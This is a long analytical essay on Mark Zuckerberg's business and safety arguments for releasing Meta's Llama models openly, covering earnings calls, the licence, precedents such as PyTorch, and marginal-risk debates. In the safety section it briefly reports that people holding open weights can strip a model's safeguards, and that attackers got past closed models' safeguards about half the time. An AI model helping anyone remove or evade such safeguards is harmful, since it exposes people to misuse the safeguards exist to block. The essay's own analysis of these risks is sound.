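# Zuckerberg's case that Meta's open-source AI is principled and also good business

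## What Zuckerberg told investors about open models in 2023 and 2024

In July 2024, Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Meta had been releasing its Llama language models for others to download since early 2023, and he argued that this was good for software developers, for Meta and for the world. By then he had been defending the practice to shareholders for more than a year on Meta's quarterly earnings calls, where he talked mostly about how it benefited Meta.

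A language model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer produces by training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Companies such as OpenAI keep their leading models closed, which means they hold the files on their own servers and charge for access. A model has open weights when its developer lets outsiders download the file. Open source is a stricter term, which the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition, reserves for software that anyone may use, study, change and share for any purpose. Its definition for AI, published in October 2024, also requires the training code and a detailed description of the training data.

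Meta relies on advertising, not software sales. Its apps took in $133.0 billion in 2023, including $131.9 billion from advertising, according to Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024).

The first model, then spelled LLaMA, came out in February 2023 under a research-only licence, and somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and allowed commercial use. People inside the company had disagreed about whether to do this, and Zuckerberg made the decision himself. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, the day of the letter. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Zuckerberg presented it as the first open model at the frontier, meaning at or near the highest capability then available.

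### The Llama licence

Most people and companies may use Llama commercially without paying. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before a model's release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Because the count is fixed at release, a smaller company that later passes the threshold keeps its rights to that version. Everyone who uses Llama must also accept a list of forbidden uses. The Llama 2 licence also barred people from using the model's output to improve any other large language model, a ban that Meta relaxed with Llama 3.1.

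Within days of the Llama 2 release, the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta calling the model open source, but Zuckerberg has continued to use the term for Llama. The Initiative's definition bars licences from discriminating against persons or groups, as the 700-million clause does, and from excluding fields of activity, as the list of forbidden uses does.

The conditions in Meta's model licence hardly matter to a ten-person company that wants to build a chatbot. They matter more to Zuckerberg's argument, because much of his evidence that openness pays comes from projects such as PyTorch, Meta's free toolkit for machine learning, whose licence has no such conditions. He did not discuss with investors how far the experience of those projects applies to a model with a partly restrictive licence.

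### The calls of 2023

Zuckerberg argued for openness before Meta adopted it as a policy. In April 2023, on the first earnings call after LLaMA's release, the model was still licensed only for research. The technology news site The Stack reported that he told analysts most companies training large language models had business models that led them towards closed development, which left an opening. He argued that if Meta helped to create an open ecosystem, much of the industry would standardise on the same tools and improve them. His argument did not depend on Llama earning money, because he expected this to make it easier for other companies to connect their services to Meta's and to keep Meta's own products at the leading edge.

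Zuckerberg spoke to investors again eight days after Llama 2's release, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023). Meta had released the model in partnership with Microsoft, and Goldman Sachs analyst Eric Sheridan asked whether this might turn Meta into a company that sells to businesses. Zuckerberg more or less said no. He explained that Meta had partnered with Microsoft because Microsoft had a public cloud service, which rents out computing power and software over the internet, while Meta had none and wasn't planning one.

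Zuckerberg wanted outside developers to help improve the model. He expected some of their work to improve safety and security, because more people examine open software and find more of its faults, and Meta can put their fixes into its own products. He expected the rest to improve efficiency. Outsiders had already quantized the first LLaMA, storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it needed less memory and could run on cheaper machines. Meta was spending so much on computing for AI that he hoped for "quite a big savings" from such improvements. He also argued that open models help with hiring, because good engineers want to work at the place that builds the tools everyone else uses, and they arrive already knowing how to use them.

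Zuckerberg also said that the largest companies do not get Llama for free, which fits less easily with the rest of his argument. If Microsoft, Amazon or Google were going to resell it through their clouds, he said, Meta should get a share of the revenue. Meta had started making such deals. He did not expect much money from them in the near term, but over the long term, "hopefully, that can be something". Susan Li, the chief financial officer, then clarified that Meta did not expect Llama to produce a separate line of business revenue.

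MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update*, an investment blog post, describes the 700-million clause more bluntly, as Meta's way of making sure that its main competitors cannot use the model for free if it becomes the industry standard. That overstates the clause a little, since the licence requires a large company to ask for permission but does not set a fee. Still, it fits the wording better than Zuckerberg's own account, which was that the term was aimed at companies with public clouds. Because the clause counts users, it covers a sufficiently large social network that would never resell anything, and it misses a cloud company with few users. The clause therefore works partly to keep Meta's rivals for people's attention from building on Llama without Meta's consent, a reason Zuckerberg did not give investors.

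The last exchange on the subject that day bears most on how firm the commitment was. Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist, asked whether open or closed models would win. Zuckerberg expected both to persist. He said a company that builds a model to sell access to it would undermine itself by giving the model away, but Meta wanted its model as a foundation for products. If sharing Llama improved the model and the team behind it, he said, the business would benefit.

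He added that some people believed it would become dangerous to put models in everyone's hands once they passed a certain level of capability. He thought nobody serious believed the models of 2023 had reached that level. He suspected that some companies made the argument because closed models suited them commercially, but granted that others made it in good faith. Because of this safety concern, he told Squali, Meta had deliberately not promised to open source "every single thing in the future". His reasoning also implies a commercial condition, since it supports sharing as long as sharing makes Meta's products better and Meta is not trying to sell the model.

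### The call of 1 February 2024

By the start of 2024, shareholders had good reason to ask what Meta's AI spending would bring them. Zuckerberg expected the company to own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, or the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s including its other processors. Li forecast capital spending of $30 billion to $37 billion. A growing part of this would go into training models that anyone could download. On Meta's call of 1 February, Zuckerberg acknowledged that people had questions about how the company benefited from releasing its models this way, and he gave the fullest answer in any of these calls.

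Zuckerberg began by saying that Meta had long followed a rule to "build and open source general infrastructure while keeping our specific product implementations proprietary". He counted Llama as infrastructure, along with PyTorch. The openness he defended covered the part of Meta's AI work that earned it nothing directly. He said nothing about releasing the models that choose which posts and ads each person sees, which nearly all of Meta's revenue depends on.

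The first benefit he claimed was that open software is typically safer, more secure and cheaper to run because its users scrutinise it and give feedback. The claim about cost is better supported than the claims about safety and security. Someone who finds a way to run Llama on half the memory can publish the method, and Meta can adopt it. The security argument applies less well to models than to ordinary software, because nobody can read several hundred billion numbers and spot a flaw the way a programmer can spot a faulty line in source code. Outsiders can still probe an open model for bad behaviour more thoroughly than a closed one, but the long record of open source code is weaker evidence that open models are secure than Zuckerberg suggested.

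He also expected open software to become an industry standard, a point he called subtle. If most outside developers write their tools, tests and add-ons for Llama, anything useful they make already fits the model that Meta runs inside its own apps, and Meta can adopt it with little work. If they built for a competitor's model instead, Meta would have to rebuild each improvement for its own system or go without. He considered the ability to learn and improve quickly "a huge advantage".

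Zuckerberg raised recruitment again, with more emphasis this time. He argued that researchers like to work on open systems that many people will use, so openness helps Meta hire the best of them, which is "a very big deal" for a company that wants to lead in a new technology.

Zuckerberg denied that Meta loses much of its advantage over competitors by spending billions on a model and then giving it away. A rival that downloads Llama gets only the weights, and turning a model into a product takes much more work. The rival also lacks Meta's data and user feedback. Zuckerberg cited hundreds of billions of publicly shared images and tens of billions of public videos on Facebook and Instagram. He put even more weight on feedback, because Meta would learn from how hundreds of millions of people used its AI services. More than 3.1 billion people were using at least one of its apps every day.

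Economists would call the model a complement of the apps, meaning a product that makes another product more valuable. A company usually gains when the complements of what it sells become cheap. Zuckerberg did not use the term on the call, but his reasoning was similar. Meta can share the model at little loss only as long as people come for the apps and the model works in the background. If people began to choose an assistant for the quality of its model, and to pay for it, the model would be the product, and by his own rule products stay proprietary.

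He also thought Meta would lose little by releasing Llama because other open models would be available anyway, so withholding it would deny competitors very little. But the availability of other open models also weakens the benefits of releasing Llama. Developers with several good open models to choose from need not standardise on Meta's, and the improvements, the shared tools and some of the appeal to recruits would go to whichever model they chose. Meta would gain far less from an open model in third place, and Zuckerberg seems to have seen this, since the advantages he claimed were those of being "the open source leader".

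He added that Meta believed in the approach "deeply", but said little else about principle on this call. He described safety as one of the most important issues in AI, yet presented even that as one of the strategic benefits.

### From April to October 2024

In April, on Meta's *First Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Li raised the forecast for capital spending to between $35 billion and $40 billion, and Zuckerberg warned investors to expect several years of spending before the new AI services became profitable. He then said that outside contributions to Llama would help limit costs, along with better training methods and Meta's own chips. His precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres.

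He also listed ways to make money from AI once the services had reached a large scale. Most were typical of an advertising company, such as ads in conversations with an assistant and more paid messaging by businesses. But he included letting people "pay to use bigger AI models and access more compute". Nine months earlier he had told Squali that selling access to models was not Meta's business. The two remarks don't strictly conflict, since selling consumers a subscription to an assistant in WhatsApp differs from selling a model to developers. Still, charging consumers for its best model would give Meta a reason to keep that model to itself, one it did not have in 2023.

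Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) took place on 31 July, eight days after the letter. Zuckerberg summarised the letter for investors, including the claims that open source would be safer and would spread prosperity more widely, then discussed what he called "Meta's own interests". He argued that to build the best apps and advertising, Meta needs access to the leading technology without depending on what competitors will allow. But a model also needs tools, ways of running it cheaply and chips tuned to it. Its developer can't supply all of these alone, and other companies will provide them only for a model they use themselves. When Citi analyst Ron Josey returned to the subject, Zuckerberg told him that a Llama kept in-house would have been less valuable to Meta's own products than the open one.

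Zuckerberg's argument that Meta should avoid depending on competitors was new for Llama, but investors had heard it a year earlier. On Meta's July 2023 call, he used it to justify the billions the company was losing on headsets and smart glasses. He complained that Apple's iPhone rules kept Meta from building features it wanted, and that Apple's restrictions on tracking users across apps had cost small businesses a great deal.

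Josey had also brought up Meta's lack of a cloud service. Zuckerberg named Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others as companies that were supporting Llama, and he counted it as an advantage that developers could get the model from any of them. Unlike in 2023, he did not mention a share of their revenue. This may mean that wide adoption had come to matter more to him than the fees, or only that the fees were small, as he had predicted. Li told investors on the same call that she expected a solid return on generative AI while Meta went on releasing Llama openly. She expected it to come from better advertising, business messaging, the Meta AI assistant and more time spent in the apps.

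Zuckerberg made his best-known disclaimer of altruism the same week, to a conference audience rather than to shareholders. He was on stage with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference in Denver. *Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg to Discuss Future of Graphics and Virtual Worlds* (Cook, 2024) had announced the conversation for 29 July. "We're not doing this because we're altruistic people", he told Huang, as Player.me reported. He thought that releasing Llama would help others, but Meta was doing it to make its own system as good as possible. He also said that he was no zealot and that Meta keeps some of its work closed. These remarks were consistent with everything he told investors, but he put the point more plainly to Huang.

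On Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), held on 30 October, Zuckerberg said that use of Llama was growing exponentially. He repeated that the closer Llama came to being the industry standard, the more its improvements would flow back into Meta's products. The chip tuning he had hoped for in July had also begun. Benzinga's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Meta's Open Source Gambit Is Paying Off* quotes him telling analysts that Nvidia and AMD were optimising their chips to run Llama well, and that this "clearly benefits us". The tuning does benefit Meta, but it is less clear that openness is the cause, because a customer with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's chips could expect some attention from Nvidia whatever its licence.

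Zuckerberg's point about outside research is stronger. Independent researchers work on Llama because they have access to it, and Meta incorporates their published findings into the model and its products. In remarks excerpted in MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 3Q'24 Update*, he said Meta would save "a huge amount of money" if one of them found a way to run the model 20 per cent more efficiently. The 20 per cent figure was hypothetical. On the July call, he had put the savings from Open Compute at billions of dollars but gave no comparable figure for Llama.

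### Which of these reasons reached the letter

In the letter, Zuckerberg gave the public most of the commercial case he had made to shareholders on the calls. He wrote that Meta cannot build the ecosystem alone, fears depending on a competitor, does not sell access to models and saved money through Open Compute, and that scrutiny makes open systems safer. He also included a version of his point about differentiation, but based it on how close the competition is and left out Meta's data and user feedback.

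The July 2024 letter doesn't mention recruitment, which Zuckerberg had called a very big deal in February. It also leaves out the portion of revenue he wanted from cloud companies, and it doesn't explicitly state the rule that Meta's products stay proprietary. Nor does it include the reservation he gave Squali in 2023, that Meta had not promised to release every future model. That reservation was public in the transcript of an earnings call, but a developer deciding whether to build a business on Llama would not have learned it from the letter.

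## The letter's business argument and its examples of Linux, PyTorch and Open Compute

Zuckerberg opened the July 2024 letter with the history of Unix. In the early days of high-performance computing, he wrote, the big technology companies each spent heavily on a closed version of this operating system, and few people thought a free alternative could catch up. Linux eventually did, and it now runs most cloud servers and, as the core of Android, most phones. He expected AI to develop the same way, and explained in three parts why open models are good for developers, for Meta and for the world. The first two parts contain the business case, and the third is mostly about safety and geopolitics.

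### The offer to developers

Zuckerberg's section for developers lists what they tell him they need. They want to adapt a model using their own data (fine-tuning) or use a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one. They don't want a supplier who can change the model, alter the terms or cut them off. Some hold data too sensitive to send to another company's servers. Developers also want to build on whatever will be the long-term standard.

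Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for roughly half of what they would pay to use a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. He was comparing a running cost with a price. OpenAI's customers pay only for the text they process, while a company that runs its own model needs the hardware ready all day. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about 405 gigabytes, and one of Nvidia's H100 chips holds 80, so the smallest practical installation is a server with eight of them. A company that keeps such a server busy may well save half. One with a few hundred queries a day would do better to rent the model from a hosting company. Because the weights are open, any host can offer them, so hosts have to compete on price. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) puts the cost of deploying open models at about a sixth of that of closed ones.

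The promise of no lock-in holds for any version a developer has already downloaded, since Meta cannot take the file back. But models go out of date quickly, and the developer still depends on Meta for the next one.

### The Apple argument

Zuckerberg began the letter's section on Meta with his fear of depending on a competitor, which he also described to investors a week later. He traced the fear to Apple, writing that building services within Apple's limits was one of his formative experiences. He had complained to investors in 2023 that Apple blocked features, and in the letter he also complained of developer fees and arbitrary rules.

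He had discussed this at more length three months earlier with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Mark Zuckerberg*. He called Apple and Google gatekeepers who take a share of the money, but said it upset him more when Apple refused to let Meta launch a feature. He worried that a handful of companies with closed models would gain the same power over what everyone else could build with AI.

Meta's worry about being subject to a competitor's rules is reasonable, but it is a reason to build a model, not to give one away. Zuckerberg more or less told Patel this when he said "it is worth it to go build a model ourselves" to avoid that position. A model kept inside Meta would protect the company just as well, at least at first. To justify releasing the model, he also needed to show that it would fall behind if only Meta used it.

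### Why he was not worried about giving away an advantage

Zuckerberg gave four replies to people who ask whether Meta is giving up a technical lead. The first, which he had also made on the July call, was that Llama needs outside companies' tools and chips tuned for it. He added that if only Meta used Llama, it would do no better than the closed versions of Unix. That comparison is too simple, because developers write plenty of tools for OpenAI's closed models, and Google keeps its largest models closed while releasing smaller ones, as Habibi (2025) points out in *Open Sourcing GPTs*. But outsiders cannot compress a closed model or rewrite the code that runs it, and those are the improvements Zuckerberg most wanted.

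He also expected AI to remain so competitive that no single release would give away much. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thought this was a good point about the race as it stood in July 2024, but expected the race to slow down eventually. Zuckerberg's own prediction that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025 also weakens the argument, because the further ahead they got, the more each release would give away. Habibi, an economist, found that developers in general were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a new model openly for each 10 points by which it beat the best existing open model on a 100-point benchmark.

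Zuckerberg's third reply, which he had also given Squali in 2023, was that Meta does not sell access to models. In July 2024 this was accurate, apart from the small sums Meta received from cloud companies, but Meta has since begun selling access.

Meta can gain when language models become cheap, because they complement its apps. Suppose a shop would pay up to $10 a month for a service that answers its customers on WhatsApp. The service needs a messaging app and a language model. If one company owns the only adequate model and charges $6 for it, Meta can collect at most $4. If several good models are free to download and running one costs $1, Meta can collect up to $9 without improving its app. It would gain even if somebody else had released the model. By releasing Llama, Meta makes this outcome more likely and makes it harder for OpenAI or Google to charge a high price for a similar model.

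Zuckerberg did not mention the effect on rivals' prices in the letter. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reports that doubters saw that effect as the whole point. In their view, Meta had come late to AI and was trying to disrupt the field with a powerful free model.

The business case for releasing the model becomes a case against it if a shop cares mainly about the model and will accept its answers through any messaging app. Zuckerberg acknowledged to Patel that releasing the model would become a trickier calculation if it "ends up being more of the product itself", but he did not think this was happening yet.

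Finally, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had released its work openly before and it had worked, citing the Open Compute Project and PyTorch. The whole letter also relies on the example of Linux. The three cases are quite different from one another and from Llama.

### Linux

Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991 as source code, the text that programmers write. Thousands of people have since worked on it, many of them employed by companies such as Intel, Red Hat and Google. A programmer who finds a fault can send a correction to the maintainers, who review it and merge it into the next version. Anyone who distributes a modified Linux must also publish the modified source. Companies, including Meta, that might otherwise have paid for a closed Unix got a better system for less money.

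Very little of this applies to model weights. In a comment under LWN's *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice of the letter on a Linux news site, one reader compared weights to compiled machine code and the training data to source code. Meta did not release the training data. An outsider can fine-tune Llama and make it much better at, say, answering medical questions, but Meta can't merge the result into its next training run, because that run normally starts from new random weights, often with a different design, and the outsider has only adjusted the old ones. Llama's users also have no duty to publish their changes. If they dislike the direction Meta takes, they can't easily continue development on their own, as programmers can with a copy of Linux, because training a competitive successor costs far too much.

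Meta does get ideas back from outside researchers. Habibi combined publication records with data from GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after LLaMA's release. Google and OpenAI can also use the published results, but findings specific to Llama's design help Meta most.

### PyTorch

PyTorch is a better test, since Meta created it. Meta released the toolkit's source code in 2016 and outsiders could contribute to it directly, but *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024) attributes 84 per cent of the recorded code changes up to September 2022 to Meta. Nvidia, Intel, AMD and Google also contributed many. Chip makers have their own reason to contribute, since PyTorch needs to run well on their hardware if they want PyTorch's users to buy it.

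In September 2022 Meta handed control of PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. The code was already free and stayed free, so only control changed. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, compared contributions before and after the handover. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher, while Meta's rose at first and then dropped. The outside increase came from chip manufacturers. App developers and cloud companies, which mainly use PyTorch, contributed no more than before.

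Yue and Nagle explain this as a hold-up problem. Once a chip maker has spent a year fitting its product to another company's software, that company can exploit its dependence. Chip makers therefore invest less unless the software's owner gives up control.

PyTorch is an awkward precedent for Zuckerberg to use because Meta no longer controls it. He wanted chip makers to tune their hardware for Llama, and some did, but Meta alone decides what the next Llama looks like, whether to release it and on what terms. PyTorch attracted more of this work after Meta gave up that sort of control. Other companies now share PyTorch's running costs too. Automated testing alone costs more than $1.5 million a month, according to the PyTorch Foundation (2026), with Meta and Amazon's cloud business paying the most, followed by Nvidia and AMD.

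### Open Compute

Facebook (now Meta) started the Open Compute Project in 2011 and published designs for servers, then for storage and racks, and later for network equipment. Zuckerberg claims in the letter that this saved billions. Facebook's *Open Compute Project Summit* (2015) gives that claim some support, reporting savings of nearly $2 billion over three years.

He told Patel that sharing the designs had lowered costs because other companies ordered equipment built to the same designs, suppliers made more of it, and the price fell for everyone. Nearly 200 companies were taking part in the Open Compute Project by 2015. Microsoft had joined in 2014, and Google followed in 2016, when it was already working with Facebook on a new rack, as Fortune (2016) reported. By 2025, buyers worldwide were spending $132 billion a year on equipment that follows the project's specifications, according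 to the Open Compute Project's *OCP Adoption* (2025). Competitors also contribute designs. AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision* lists a recent one that Google, Meta and Microsoft wrote jointly for a power rack for AI equipment.

It is less clear how much of the $2 billion came from sharing the designs. Facebook credited the savings to "OCP and related efficiency work", and much of that work would have saved money even if Facebook had kept the designs secret. SiliconANGLE (2014) reported that the original server design was 38 per cent more energy-efficient and cost 24 per cent less. The $2 billion figure combines these engineering gains with whatever Facebook gained from larger production runs.

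Models also lack the mechanism Zuckerberg described. Servers get cheaper when factories make more of them, but copying a model's weights already costs almost nothing. The closest equivalent is in the hardware that runs the model, because chip makers have more reason to tune their products for a model that many of their customers use.

Facebook also had no hardware lead to give up, since Google and Amazon already designed their own hardware and kept it secret. Business Insider's *Facebook Saved 'Over $1 Billion' By Inventing Its Own Computers* reports that Zuckerberg said at Open Compute's 2014 summit that the first company to design something sometimes gains by keeping it proprietary, but that Facebook did much better by collaborating. That reasoning fits a company that is catching up, as Meta was with Llama, better than it fits the industry leader he expected Meta to become.

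### What a 10 per cent saving is worth

Meta can't expect outsiders to improve its next model directly, but it can hope for better tools, tuned chips and cheaper inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Outside researchers created vLLM and SGLang, two widely used free programs for running models, and Meta's later Muse Spark Open ran on both at its release in October 2026. Meta still did some of the tuning itself. *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's PyTorch team, describes new low-level code that increased the model's overall throughput on an AMD chip by 3 per cent.

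Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over time, or a hundred billion or more. If people found ways to do this 10 per cent more efficiently, he said, Meta would save "billions or tens of billions of dollars". Ten per cent of $100 billion is $10 billion, which fits "billions", but saving "tens of billions" would require total spending of at least $200 billion. Meta is now on course to spend that much, as it expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 alone, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

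However, he was talking about running models more cheaply and applied the percentage to everything Meta spends on AI, including training. Meta's forecast for 2026 does not separate the two, so any estimate has to assume a share for inference. The middle of the forecast is $140 billion. If a quarter of that pays for running language models, the bill is $35 billion and a 10 per cent saving is worth $3.5 billion. If the share is half, the saving is $7 billion. It could not be more than $14 billion even if Meta spent the whole amount on inference. (Capital spending is only a stand-in here, because it leaves out electricity and buys machines that last for years.)

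Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta probably uses much more computing power for inference, relative to training, than most AI companies do, because it serves so many people. This suggests that inference makes up a high share of Meta's computing. But Meta uses a lot of its computing to choose videos and posts, and a faster way of running Llama may not help with that.

Meta would also have made some of the saving without openness. Its engineers would have found certain improvements themselves, and it can use vLLM whether or not it releases a model. If openness accounts for a fifth of the 10 per cent, it saves Meta $700 million rather than $3.5 billion. That is still a lot of money for little extra work, but it is only half a per cent of the year's capital spending, and Meta might earn more by selling access to a good enough model.

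### The objection that openness entrenches Meta

Some critics accept that openness is good business for Meta and object to it partly for that reason. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made this case most fully in a 2024 *Nature* article, "Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters". They accept that open models can be more transparent and that people can reuse and extend them. But they argue that this does little to reduce the dominance of the largest companies, because training a leading model still takes computing power, data and labour that very few can afford, and those same companies control the main routes to customers. They add that a company that gives its technology away gets free improvements and can set the standard. PyTorch is one of their examples, since developers who use it build systems that fit easily into Meta's.

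*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) makes the related point that the creators of an open system and its other contributors still decide how to design and release it. A critic quoted by Chan and Ortutay (2026) went further, saying that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models, even if they were fully open.

That goes too far. A hospital that runs Llama on its own servers and keeps its patients' records there has clearly benefited. The best reply to Widder and her co-authors is that most developers in 2024 were choosing between an open model from one very large company and a closed model from another. With the open one they could change hosts, inspect and modify the model, and keep using it if Meta changed its mind. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) criticizes the leading firms' power, but suggests that others may benefit from their competition and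 that openness may help other firms catch up by learning from the technology. This reply answers the objection fairly well for people who use models, but less well for anyone who wants to compete with Meta in making them, because they still have to pay for the training.

The objection also doesn't refute Zuckerberg's section on Meta. If Widder, Whittaker and West are right, releasing Llama was even better for Meta's business than he admitted.

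### What the letter concedes about Meta's motives

Zuckerberg was open about much of Meta's self-interest, and nearly everything in his section on Meta is a commercial reason. But he left out recruitment, the hoped-for cloud revenue and the other points he had kept for investors. He also didn't mention that Meta might charge consumers for bigger models, an idea he had raised on the April call and that is in some tension with his third reply.

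The letter also leaves out the conditions Zuckerberg had given Patel. When Patel asked whether Meta would release a completely safe model that had cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah".

Meta's business interest doesn't make Zuckerberg's arguments wrong. Whether Llama costs half as much to run as GPT-4o depends on hardware and prices, and a neutral engineer would get the same answer he does. He attributes a similar motive to closed providers, writing that their revenue is one reason they lobby governments against open source. He is probably right, but that doesn't refute their arguments either. A business interest can even make a promise easier to believe, because a company that profits from releasing its models doesn't have to be generous to keep doing it.

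Meta may stop releasing open models once it no longer profits from doing so. A developer who built on Llama because of the letter was relying on Meta to keep benefiting from outsiders' work, to have no large lead worth protecting, and to earn little from selling access. Zuckerberg presented these as facts about Meta's business, but he did not point out to developers that Meta's reason to keep releasing models depended on them.

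## The letter's arguments about safety and China

Releasing a model also affects people who never use it. In the last part of the letter, "Why Open Source AI Is Good for the World", Zuckerberg argued that open models are safer than closed ones and give the United States its best chance of staying ahead of China. He relied on six premises:

1. AI can cause harm unintentionally, as when a model gives someone bad health advice, or intentionally, when somebody uses it to hurt people.
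2. Most worries about AI concern unintentional harm, and open models are safer in this respect because many people can examine them.
3. The starting point for judging misuse is whether a model makes more harm possible than the information anyone can quickly find with a search engine.
4. If individuals one day use AI to create entirely new harms, governments and large institutions will be able to stop them, because they will have similar models and more computing power.
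5. Closing American models would not keep them from China, which could steal them, but would keep them from startups, universities and small businesses.
6. The American advantage is open and decentralised innovation, so the US is more likely to keep its lead if its companies release their models.

He expected governments to conclude that supporting open models was in their interest.

### Unintentional harm and outside scrutiny

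Zuckerberg's category of unintentional harm ranges from bad health advice to scenarios in which a system copies itself or pursues some goal at humanity's expense. Outside scrutiny helps more with some of these harms than with others.

Researchers can't read weights like source code, but they can do things with them that a closed service doesn't allow. They can study what happens inside the model as it produces an answer, or run it without the developer's filters. They can also repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later, whereas companies with closed models regularly retire old versions. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues describe these as scientific benefits in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but add that some questions, such as where a model picked up a bias, also require access to the training data. The National Telecommunications and Information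 Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to the president published the same month as the letter. It considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing but insufficient for the most thorough kind.

Finding a fault in Llama also doesn't fix the copies people already have. Meta can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall or update those copies, or see what people do with them. A company with a closed model can change it for every user overnight. Zuckerberg also pointed to Llama Guard, a separate Meta model that screens Llama's inputs and outputs, but it protects users only where developers choose to run it.

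His commercial hopes are also in tension with this premise. Kapoor and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way. Open models reduce this danger because users adapt them in different ways. But Zuckerberg wanted Llama to become the industry standard, and a fault in a standard model would affect many products at once.

The security record of open source software provides very little evidence about the most extreme scenarios, such as an AI system copying itself. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis.

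### The comparison with a search engine

Zuckerberg's comparison with a search engine is a simple test of what researchers call marginal risk, the harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues had proposed a stricter test five months earlier. An analyst first describes the threat and the people behind it, then establishes how much of this harm already happens and what defences exist. The analyst next looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, asks how easily the defences could adapt, and states what remains uncertain.

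"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" reviewed seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not demonstrated that open models added risk, though this did not show that the models were safe. One of its 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked for Meta, though most of the others came from universities and non-profits.

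Kapoor and colleagues also assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for automated tools that find security holes in software, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone, and people had already done clear harm this way. Llama was mainly a text model, so this case doesn't count against it directly. But it shows that the search-engine test is too narrow, because a search engine can only find pictures that already exist.

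NTIA compared open models with closed models, open models already in circulation, and search engines. It found in July 2024 that no model gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights but did not rule out restricting later models, and it recommended that the government monitor them. Zuckerberg could fairly say this supported his case for the models available at the time. But NTIA also warned that evidence of a dangerous capability might appear only after someone had released a model with it.

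The comparison with existing open models is easy to abuse. If ten companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that it added very little risk, although the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. NTIA cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another. The comparison is also weakest as a defense for the developer of the leading model, which Zuckerberg expected Llama to be from 2025.

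Later tests make the search-engine comparison less reassuring. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. People usually get help with practical troubleshooting from an experienced colleague, not a search engine. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Since similar models were already available, OpenAI's release probably added little. Anyone trying to make a weapon would also need materials, equipment and skill.

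The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by a large group of outside experts, concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when a model has open weights, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. This is partly because people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards more easily than users of a closed service can get around them. Closed services are far from secure, though. An earlier update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which skilled attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

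The search-engine test was a reasonable starting point in 2024, but it is no longer enough. Zuckerberg's own position had shifted somewhat by July 2025, when he wrote that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

### Whether large institutions can stop small attackers

Zuckerberg accepted in the letter that individuals might one day use AI to create new kinds of harm, but he thought the answer was a balance of power. He argued that if everyone has models of a similar generation, those with more computing power, usually governments and large institutions, can keep the others in check. He returned to this theme in August 2026, writing that relying on an extreme concentration of power for safety "seems inherently problematic", as quoted in The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

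Zuckerberg's evidence was Meta's experience with its own social networks, where its large AI systems catch spammers and scammers who use smaller ones. But Meta owns those networks, so it can see every public post and delete any of them, while nobody can see that much of what happens in the world's laboratories or power stations. A scam that gets through on a social network also does limited damage before somebody reports it.

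Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told Time that an attacker needs to get lucky only once, while a defender must succeed every time. If defenders stop 99 per cent of attacks and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is about 63 per cent. To bring that below 1 per cent, they would have to stop about 99.99 per cent. A bank can tolerate stopping only 99 per cent of phishing emails, but that rate would be intolerable if each successful attack started an epidemic. More computing power may not help enough, since it can speed up the design of a vaccine but not its manufacture and distribution, which take months.

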